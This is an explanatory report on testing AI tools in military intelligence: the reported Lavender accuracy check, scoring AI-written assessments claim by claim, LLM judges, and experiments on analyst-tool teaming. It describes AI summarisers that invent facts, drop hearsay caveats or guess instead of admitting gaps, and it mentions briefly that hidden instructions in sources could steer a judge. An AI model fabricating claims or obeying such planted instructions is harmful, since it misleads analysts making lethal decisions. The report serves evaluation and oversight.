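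The most consequential reported sample check concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The account comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) interviewed with the news site Local Call. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found Lavender 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved its sweeping use. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

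The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine, the officer described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army ranked the results and set a threshold. The officer also stressed that people made the decisions, which fits the IDF's account. The lecture makes it likely that such a tool existed, but it is not evidence for the 90 percent figure. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports the same figure,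 also from unnamed sources, so it may not be independent confirmation.

If the officers' account is accurate, the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already selected. Their 90 percent figure is therefore its precision, the share of selected people who were correctly marked, and does not measure how many militants the system missed. If, for example, they checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the 95 percent interval would run from about 86 to 93 percent. Among 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrongly marked, with a central estimate of 3,700.

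This range covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which 300 people were selected, and assumes that the sample represents everyone on the later list, which is doubtful. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed about their research on Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describe the army lowering the threshold to match the aircraft it had available. If the original threshold marked 25,000 people with a 10 percent error rate, and a lower one added 12,000 people with a 30 percent error rate, the total would be 6,100 errors, which is outside the range. A check made at one threshold therefore does not establish the error rate at another. The British think tank RUSI adds that there has been no sign of a process for correcting the model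 while it was in use.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear what counted as a correct label. +972 Magazine describes the 90 percent in one place as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another as the share who belonged to its military wing. Those are different groups, since Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. The IDF's statement defines a lawful target more narrowly, as a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly participates in hostilities.

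Suppose the checkers counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct identification, and 30 of their 270 correct cases were police officers or civil defence workers who took no part in the fighting. By the IDF's standard, precision would be 80 percent, and 7,400 of the 37,000 people would have been misidentified. Checking 3,000 people instead of 300 would narrow the interval to between 89 and 91 percent, but it would still be centred on 90 percent rather than 80.

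Testimonies that Haaretz published in October 2026 suggest that people, as well as software, applied labels loosely. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* quotes a veteran who said that untrained staff marked as a target anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, and that only some of these people were fighters. If staff like these wrote the labels used to check Lavender's accuracy, it could have matched every label and still marked civilians.

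Phones add another source of error. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Gazans changed phones constantly during the war and gave them to friends or relatives. A checker may correctly conclude from a phone's history that it belonged to a militant, even though his brother now carries it. The checker therefore has to establish who has the phone today.

A better check would have started with a written definition of a correct label, agreed on with a lawyer. People who had not seen the scores would then have labelled each case from evidence the system did not use, and repeated the labelling whenever the threshold changed.

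## Judging tools that summarise and write assessments

Testers can count a detector's mistakes because it either flags a launcher or doesn't. A written report is harder to judge because it can get every date right and still mislead, for instance by omitting that its main source was repeating gossip. Its accuracy score also depends on whether testers count sentences or facts. Suppose a report has three correct sentences containing two facts each and a fourth containing a single false claim. It is 75 percent accurate by sentence but 86 percent accurate by fact. Neither score reflects how much the error matters, such as whether it concerns the target or the weather.

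### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose an all-source team is testing a tool that summarises reports, and gives it four about one depot:

- **Report A, human source, 3 March.** A driver heard from a cousin who works at the depot that three missile launchers arrived on the night of 2 March. The driver did not see them.
- **Report B, imagery, 3 March.** Two long vehicles stand under netting at the depot. The imagery analyst thinks they may be launchers but can't rule out cranes.
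- **Report C, signals, 4 March.** The depot's duty officer asks for extra guards, and for fuel for three heavy vehicles.
- **Report D, open sources, 4 March.** A local news site describes a power cut in the nearest town.

If a tool writes five sentences, a tester splits them into claims that can each be true or false on their own, then checks each claim against the report it cites. A claim is supported if the report confirms it, unsupported if the report doesn't address it, and contradicted if the report conflicts with it.

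| Sentence in the draft | Claims to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three missile launchers reached the depot on the night of 2 March (Report A). | The arrival, the date | Both supported |
| An image from 3 March shows two long vehicles there under netting, which may be launchers or cranes (Report B). | What the image shows, what the vehicles may be | Both supported |
| On 4 March the duty officer asked for extra guards and for fuel for three heavy vehicles (Report C). | The guards, the fuel | Both supported |
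| The missile brigade's commander visited the depot that day (Report D). | The visit | Unsupported |
| The launchers will probably leave within a week. | None, because this is a judgement | Scored separately |

Six of the seven factual claims are supported. The fourth sentence has a false citation, since Report D is about a power cut. The tester should then search the other three reports for the visit. None mentions it, so the tool made the visit up. If one had, the tool would only have cited the wrong document. If Report C had placed the commander at headquarters all day, the claim would be contradicted, which is usually worse because the reports given to the tool contained the right answer.

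The draft also omits that the driver heard about the launchers second-hand. The claim check can't reveal this, because both claims in the first sentence match Report A. To find omissions, someone has to read the sources and list the points a summary must contain, preferably before seeing the draft, because a fluent draft influences what seems important. If the tool had left out the commander's visit, all its factual claims would have been supported, but its most alarming sentence would still have been based on what a cousin said.

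Longer reports are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a report with 40 claims has only a 45 percent chance of containing no errors. The team should therefore record both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of drafts with at least one error serious enough to change a reader's decision.

### Scoring the judgement

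No source document can confirm the fifth sentence, so experts have to judge whether the evidence justifies it. American agencies have common rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The rules grew out of a law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction (McMahon, 2024).

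The directive's nine tradecraft standards cover sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of information from assumptions and judgements, alternative explanations, relevance to the reader, logic, changes from earlier assessments, accuracy and visual material. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, adds detail on sourcing. Writers must cite a source whenever a judgement depends on one, should cite the most original source available, and must describe whatever affects its credibility. Here is how a panel might score the depot draft on four of these points.

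| Standard | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Poor | One citation is false, and the draft presents hearsay as an observation |
| Uncertainty | Fair | "Probably" is an approved term, but the draft doesn't explain why the judgement is uncertain |
| Alternatives | Fair | The second sentence mentions cranes, but the fifth takes it for granted that the vehicles are launchers |
| Logic | Poor | Without the invented visit, only the fuel suggests a departure, and the extra guards may mean that the vehicles are staying |

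The panel should keep these scores apart, or a tool could make up for an invented visit with a good paragraph on alternatives.

High scores don't guarantee a correct assessment. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind Directive 203: that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. Marcoci and colleagues found the first assumption doubtful without several raters. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) also questions the efficiency of ODNI's scale for rating reports and its treatment of expertise.

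AI drafts add a problem that the directive did not have to address. An evaluator can ask a human author which source supports a sentence and why they set aside another explanation. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that a generated report can have the structure and confident language of an assessment without a recoverable record of its sources. Asking the model afterwards is a weak substitute because its explanation is more generated text. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) reports that Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame told a 2026 conference that no AI can yet explain its decisions and reasoning. The tool therefore has to save the link between each claim and its source passage while it writes.

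In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported. Readers can see from the service's name how the writer found something, but Directive 206 still calls for the original source. It also requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year. This rule seems to cover conversations with a language model, and evaluators would need that record to reconstruct an error.

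### Errors that read well

Anyone who opens Report D can easily see that the tool invented a commander. Other errors are harder to see because the source contains something close to what the tool wrote.

Suppose the second sentence had read "An image shows two launchers under netting". The tool would have turned the imagery analyst's guess into a fact, which Directive 203's third standard forbids. An all-source analyst could notice the missing "may be" from the text of Report B alone. The imagery analyst is better placed, because they can look at the picture again and say how good the guess was. In a long report they should check the nouns first, because words like "launcher", "headquarters" and "convoy" are often an analyst's conclusions about a shape on the ground.

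Copies of one report can look like independent confirmation. Suppose the team thinks there is a 25 percent chance that launchers are at the depot, and that a report of launchers is four times as likely if they are there as if they are not. One report raises the chance to 57 percent, which Directive 203 calls "likely", and three independent reports raise it to 96 percent, which it calls "almost certain". But if an ally rewrote the driver's story and a third agency summarised the ally's version, the team still has only one report, and the chance remains 57 percent.

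Directive 206 encourages writers to state which of their sources meaningfully corroborate one another. The tool can do this only if it has information on where each report came from, which agencies often hide to protect the source. The all-source analyst sees all three reports and may suspect a common origin, but the officer who handles the human source can confirm it, since they know whether the ally also talks to the driver. For public material, an open-source specialist can trace the copies to the first post.

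A lost caveat contributed to one of the best-known failures in American intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a source codenamed Curveball fabricated information about alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Evidence of the fabrication never reached policymakers, according to *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. People lost that caveat, but an AI summariser could drop others like it, because its task is to shorten text and phrases such as "did not see them" add length. A human intelligence officer is best placed to notice when a caveat is missing. Directive 206 requires descriptions of intelligence sources to come from the source documents, and a writer who changes one substantially must indicate the change and give a reason. Software can therefore list every description that differs from the original, and the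 officer can decide which differences matter.

Probability words can shift by one step each time a tool summarises a summary. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. A strike planner who needs at least 83 percent certainty should reject anything that is only "likely", but might accept it once a summariser has written "very likely". An all-source analyst can find such changes by comparing the summary with the original. When the original is a foreign-language intercept, the panel also needs a signals linguist. The Russian *dolzhny pribyt'* can mean that vehicles must arrive or that they are due to arrive, and a translation tool that writes "will arrive" removes that doubt before the text reaches the summariser.

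The directive also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood describes how probable an event is, and confidence describes how good the evidence is. A reader could take "We have high confidence that the launchers will probably leave" to mean that they are almost certain to leave. Software can search for this error, but an expert still has to decide whether the evidence justifies the stated confidence.

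Testers should also ask for facts that the documents don't contain, such as the name of the depot's commander. The right answer is that the reports don't give it. At the NSDPI conference, Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that models tend not to indicate when they lack an answer. A tool that guesses in this test will probably also guess to fill gaps in its summaries, where guesses are harder to notice because nobody has asked a question.

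### Running the same test again

A language model can write a different summary of the same documents each time it runs. Suppose the tool omits the driver's caveat in three drafts out of ten. Testing it five times instead of once would cut the chance of missing the fault from 70 percent to 17 percent.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how much a model's behaviour varies when testers repeat exactly the same prompt, from perturbation stability, which is how much it varies when they change details that should make no difference. For example, testers could shuffle the depot reports, write "2 Mar." for "2 March", or rename the town, and the set of supported claims should stay the same.

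They should also make a change that ought to alter the summary. If they edit the report so that the driver saw the launchers personally, the summary should drop the hearsay caveat. A tool that attaches "according to second-hand reporting" to every human source would produce stable summaries but get this one wrong.

The most recent evidence on consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five scored between about 81 and 92 percent, with an average of 86 percent.

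These results don't give an error rate for summaries. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had got wrong during development, so failures should be more common than on ordinary questions. But the gap between the two scores matters for vetting, because a programme that runs each test case once reports the first kind of score. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. A tool that summarises both photographs and intercepts therefore needs a separate score for each.

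Rates of invented content are harder to find. The review by Palmieri and colleagues found only one for a complete open-source intelligence system, which was 4 percent. If that were the share of claims that were invented, and each claim were independent of the others, only about one in five reports with 40 claims would contain no invented claims. Scores for earlier general models are a poor guide to current ones, and even a current model's score would come from different documents and a different task. A unit can get a relevant rate by measuring it on its own reports, with the version it intends to use.

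### Using another model as the judge

Checking 500 drafts by hand, with 40 claims each, would take about 333 hours at one minute a claim. A second language model could do it overnight, which is why many developers use one as a judge. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and that the order of the answers can change the verdict.

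Epstein's own experiment examines how much freedom a judge should have. It uses a wargame in which scripted players propose actions and state their odds of success. A judge turns the odds into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept every die roll the same and changed only the judge. The judges, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 2,268 new rulings, then 2,194 more when they ruled on the same actions again.

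The judge's consistency depended more on whether a rulebook proposed the target than on which model was the judge. Rerunning the same judge changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when a rulebook proposed the target and the judge could adjust it, and 14 to 16 percent when the judge set the target alone. Switching to the other model changed only about 3 percentage points more than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

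A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone had produced, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. A vetting team that compared average scores would have seen almost no difference between the panel and the rulebook. The panel's answers also didn't show which rulings were doubtful. Its members disagreed about as much on rulings that changed as on those that didn't, and none of them chose the "not sure" option in 1,511 individual rulings.

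Epstein measured consistency but not correctness, since the game has no right answers and no human panel ruled on the same actions. Proposing actions with dice is also very different from checking a summary, and Epstein argues that the result extends to ordinary grading but says this still needs testing. Even so, the result favours giving an AI judge one claim, one source passage and a choice of three marks over asking it to rate a whole report from 1 to 10.

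The team needs experts to find out whether the judge is right. Suppose three of them privately check 300 randomly chosen claims and agree that 30 are faulty.

| | Experts: faulty | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faulty | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Judge: sound | 6 | 261 | 267 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 95 percent of the claims, but a judge that called every claim sound would reach 90 percent. The more useful figures are that it catches 80 percent of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 3.3 percent of the sound ones. With those two rates, the team can correct the judge's count when it scores a large new batch:

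true share of faulty claims = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If the judge flags 6 percent of the new claims, the corrected estimate is (0.06 − 0.033) / (0.80 − 0.033), or about 3.5 percent. This is still rough because the catch rate comes from only 30 faulty claims, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 61 to 92 percent. Both rates may also change with a new version of the tool, especially if its errors are better written, so experts should check a fresh sample for each version.

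The team should check what kinds of error the judge missed in the six cases. If five are lost caveats, the judge may be good enough at catching false citations but useless at catching hearsay presented as fact. The team should also run the judge twice on the same claims, and compare its disagreements with the experts to the experts' disagreements with one another. Instructions to the tool hidden in a source document may also steer the judge.

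Some conclusions depend on very few judgements. In Epstein's study, one of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and it changed in at least one game whenever a judge ruled a second time. Another finding, based on 190 rulings, almost never changed. If a vetting team has only 15 test cases about fabricating sources, experts should score all 15 and leave the thousands of routine date checks to the judge.

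### Research on better drafts

Analysts do their own writing with REASON, one of two IARPA programmes in this area. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software suggests evidence the analyst hasn't considered as they draft, and helps them determine which explanation has the strongest support. A panel could borrow the programme's definitions, given by HSToday, for its logic score. They define reasoning as the stated justification for a judgement, and treat it as weak if it fails to substantiate the judgement or contains a logical flaw. The tool gave no justification for the fifth sentence of the depot draft, so by that definition the sentence has no reasoning to score.

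The second programme, BENGAL, studies the weaknesses of language models themselves. IARPA's *BENGAL* lists quickly summarising multilingual information among the uses the agency wants to make safe. IARPA announced the programme in late 2023 and later chose the teams to carry it out, its director told MeriTalk and others. The public descriptions of both programmes give aims but no results that a unit could use to choose a tool.

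The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* cites the CIA's Michael Ellis as saying that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. This shows the agency takes the problem seriously, but the analysts' work isn't a controlled experiment and comes with no error rates. According to the same article, some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

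### Reports for a unit in the field

The two directives suit an assessment that several people have time to review. Duffield, a Royal Air Force officer, argues in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* (2024) that much military intelligence work does not allow for this. A deployed team may have only a few analysts, who work directly for the commander they inform, and nobody to run a chain of quality checks. A unit may also plan and carry out a mission in under 24 hours. Duffield wants standards for such work to give more weight to qualities other than rigour, and forces to accredit analysts as well as their reports. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* similarly criticises the American standards for dating from a time when long written reports were the main product.

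The directives are more flexible than these criticisms suggest. Under Directive 203, agencies must apply its standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and production timeline. When a unit-level operation can't wait, Directive 206 lets an agency publish first and reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days. The reissued version helps a later investigator, but it comes too late for a battery commander who has ten minutes to decide whether to move.

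Duffield's case for accrediting people is persuasive when a trained analyst writes the report, because the analyst can answer a question over the radio. It applies poorly to a draft written by a language model. If an accredited analyst approves the draft without reading the sources, the accreditation is no assurance that anyone checked the draft against them. Lack of time is also a weaker reason for leaving out source passages, because software can attach one to every claim in seconds, although a person still needs time to read them.

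A tactical report can be much shorter than a strategic assessment and still meet a few fixed requirements. A report on a depot, for example, could read: "Possible launchers at northern depot, seen 3 March. Two vehicles, could be cranes. Second-hand report says three." A panel should score this on whether it arrived in time and whether a commander could tell which details were seen first-hand and which were second-hand. It needn't lose marks for lacking a section on alternatives, since "could be cranes" gives one.

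## Testing analysts and tool together

An accurate tool and a capable analyst can make worse decisions together than the tool would make alone. Suppose the launcher tool nominates 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are fuel trucks. An analyst reviews every nomination, correctly rejects 40 of the trucks and mistakenly rejects 45 of the launchers. Together they judge 895 vehicles correctly (855 launchers and 40 trucks), compared with 900 for the tool alone.

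Two rates determine the result. The catch rate, c, is the share of the tool's errors that the analyst corrects, here 40 percent. The wrongful-override rate, w, is the share of its right answers that the analyst overturns, here 5 percent. If a is the tool's accuracy, then

pair's accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

The analyst improves on the tool only if c is more than a / (1 − a) times w. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, c must be more than nine times w, but this analyst's c is eight times w. If the tool is right 99 percent of the time, c must be more than 99 times w.

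| Change | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| Halve the wrongful overrides, from 5% to 2.5% | 91.8% |
| Halve the tool's errors, from 10% to 5% | 92.3% |
| Halve the errors that the analyst misses, from 60% to 30% | 92.5% |

Halving the number of errors the analyst misses helps most, but the analyst would have to catch 70 percent of the tool's errors instead of 40. Lowering the rate of wrongful overrides by one percentage point helps nine times as much as raising the catch rate by one point, because the analyst sees nine launchers for every truck. Reducing wrongful overrides may also be easier, for instance if analysts have to name the feature that rules out a launcher before they override the tool. Improving the tool helps too, but the pair would still do worse than the improved tool alone, which would be right 95 percent of the time.

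Suppose a targeting cell counts nominating a truck as 20 times worse than losing a launcher. If each lost launcher scores 1 point and each nominated truck scores 20, the tool's 100 trucks total 2,000 points, while the pair's 60 trucks and 45 lost launchers total 1,245. The review is therefore worthwhile for this cell even though it lowers accuracy. But only 93.4 percent of the accepted nominations are launchers, and the cell requires at least 95 percent. To meet that minimum, the analyst would have to catch 55 percent of the trucks.

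### Why the pair can do worse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three British and American aircrew in two accidents. Faulty automatic identification contributed to both, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

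People can also trust a machine too little. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew had rejected that identification. This account comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Another cause is counting the same evidence twice. An analyst who sees a long shadow and leans towards "launcher" may feel surer when the tool agrees, but if the tool relied on the same shadow, its answer adds no new evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect on accuracy. If an analyst who is right 84 percent of the time alone gives full weight to a tool that is right 75 percent of the time, and the two use entirely separate evidence, the formula puts the pair's accuracy at about 88.5 percent.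 If the analyst already has all the tool's evidence and doesn't realise it, the pair is right only 82.7 percent of the time. With the same overlap, a weaker tool that is right 60 percent of the time would reduce the analyst's accuracy less, to 83.4 percent. So this analyst would gain more from a tool that reads radar images than from a better detector for the same photograph.

Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they deserved, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, did better alone than with a person. Comparing only assisted and unassisted people would have shown the large gain but neither of these problems.

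Experts do not always benefit from AI help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. A later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) suggests two reasons: people gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

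Some pairs of analyst and tool do better. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that suggests relevant background information to people investigating computer security alerts. In its user study, participants classified alerts 21.1 percent more accurately and took 24 percent less time with the assistant. Double counting should be less of a problem here because the assistant offers evidence that people may lack. In a few cases, however, analysts who accepted a suggestion made a worse decision.

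### The three-way experiment

A unit therefore needs to compare analysts alone, the tool alone, and analysts using the tool, all on the same cases. The US government wants this comparison too. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and ODNI asked companies for an "evaluation harness", meaning the software and methods to test any vendor's AI in a standard way, under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), the harness must let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for people, AI and teams of both, and must simulate operational stress and failing networks. As Peck reports in Military Times, the agencies want to know whether people working with AI do a mission better than people or AI would separately. Their notice is a request for proposals, so it shows what the government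 thinks it should measure but contains no results.

The main practical difficulty is that analysts remember images they have already judged, so they can't judge them afresh with the tool. Evaluators can solve this by splitting the images into two sets of similar difficulty and randomly assigning the analysts to four groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A alone | Set B with the tool |
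| 2 | Set B alone | Set A with the tool |
| 3 | Set A with the tool | Set B alone |
| 4 | Set B with the tool | Set A alone |

The tool also runs alone on both sets. Some analysts judge each image with the tool and others judge it without, and practice or tiredness in the second session affects both conditions equally.

The first two groups follow the design of *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 US intelligence analysts tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones before and after a 30-minute training session. The untrained session had to come first because training can't be undone, but a tool can be switched off, which makes the other two groups possible.

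The cases must include enough of the tool's errors, including some confident ones. If 20 analysts each see 100 outputs and ten of them are wrong, the analysts have 200 chances to catch an error. A measured catch rate of 40 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 33 to 47 percent, or somewhat wider because the same analysts and images recur. Adding more errors would narrow the interval but could teach analysts to distrust the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes one way to limit this problem. The experimenters planted wrong verdicts in a queue of suspicious emails and told one group that the AI was right 80 percent of the time when it called an email malicious and 95 percent of the time when it did not. They also based part of participants' pay on accuracy and speed. A unit should tell its analysts the tool's accuracy only if users in the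 field will know it too.

Confirming a half-point gap between the pair and the tool alone would take about 27,000 judgements, and few units could run a trial that large. The catch rate and the wrongful-override rate are easier to estimate, and they show what needs to change.

Time limits should match the work. Kamali and colleagues gave analysts unlimited time, so their results show what careful people can do rather than how they perform on a busy night. The unit can run some cases at the normal pace and others at the pace of its busiest day. It should also show analysts information in the same order as in the field. If they normally see the tool's yellow box before they have formed a view, a trial that asks for their own answer first tests a different way of working, which can greatly affect the results. Singh (2025) compared several ways of combining people and AI to find improvised bombs,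 and changing only the person's role significantly changed the results while the AI's technical performance stayed the same.

For each session, the testers should record:

- accuracy, with false alarms and misses counted separately
- time per case, including cases that the analyst sends back or leaves unfinished
- the catch rate, split between the tool's confident errors and its hesitant ones
- wrongful overrides, with the analyst's reason for each
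- the analyst's confidence, because a wrong output can make someone surer of a mistake they had already made
- workload, from a short questionnaire and from any fall in accuracy towards the end of a shift

### What studies of automation bias have measured

Much of the military evidence comes from one experiment run on two populations. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong and was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

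People changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that they changed an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much.

The measure is a weak guide to bias because people also change their answers when they correct mistakes. Respondents averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The respondents were members of the general public doing one simple task.

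In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The difference in switching remained after adjusting for practice scores. The groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took part three years later.

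Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The public's 1,592 rounds are close to the roughly 1,560 expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and there was nothing to change. A vetting team should count a rejection only when the tool's advice differed from the analyst's first answer.

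Few studies test working analysts, and the recent ones don't test analysts and AI tools together. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, analysts began with 72 percent accuracy, close to the 75 percent that members of the public had scored on a larger pool of similar images. Training raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 15.4), mostly because they stopped calling real photographs fake. None of the analysts had an AI aid. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a comparison of two chatbots with human analysts on ODNI's rating scale. The chatbots were weakest at describing source quality, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from judgements, and strongest at analysing alternatives, showing relevance and making arguments. An analyst who added the missing source descriptions to a chatbot's draft might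 produce a better report than either could alone, but the university's account mentions no test of this.

Research on open-source intelligence has the same gap. Palmieri and colleagues found that evaluation by human analysts was "largely absent" from the studies they surveyed. They still recommend that AI help collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that analysts will catch the AI's errors, and few of the studies tested whether they do.

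### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and machines at planning in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, in summer 2025, crews chose the best available weapon for each target with and without new software, while a research unit collected data on performance and workload. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as crews alone and was about as accurate as people. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

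Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one vendor's output. The extra options are therefore useful only if the software also ranks them reliably, which has to be tested separately.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to devise whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or the defence of a drifting warship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

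The comparison favours the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material for its software. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. A fairer test would pick the best tool and the best crew on one set of problems, then score both on another. The Air Force officer in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

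Neither account of DASH 3 includes how good the plans were when people used the tools. One lieutenant told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The third arm of the experiment would measure whether crews fixed the other 20 percent. A later DASH compared runs with and without vendors' software, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures.

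### Whether human review makes a tool safe

In September 2026, months after the strike on a school in Minab, witnesses told Congress that human approval of AI-enabled decisions may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The opening example shows why, since 60 fuel trucks passed review even though the analyst looked at all 1,000 nominations.

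Review also takes a lot of time. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 nominations take one reviewer 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If a lawyer has to spend as long on each one, the total is 84 shifts. The analyst in the example spends more than eight hours for every truck caught. That may well be worth it to spare a civilian driver. But a commander who wants 1,000 nominations reviewed in a day and assigns three people leaves them 86 seconds for each. A catch rate measured at 20 minutes per review would be weak evidence of the catch rate at that speed.

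A second analyst would help if the two worked independently and either could reject a nomination. At the same rates, they would accept only 36 trucks, and about 96 percent of the accepted nominations would be launchers. However, the second review would take another 42 shifts, and the analysts would reject about 43 more launchers. Giving one analyst an image from a later satellite pass or the signals reports should help more than having both examine the same image.

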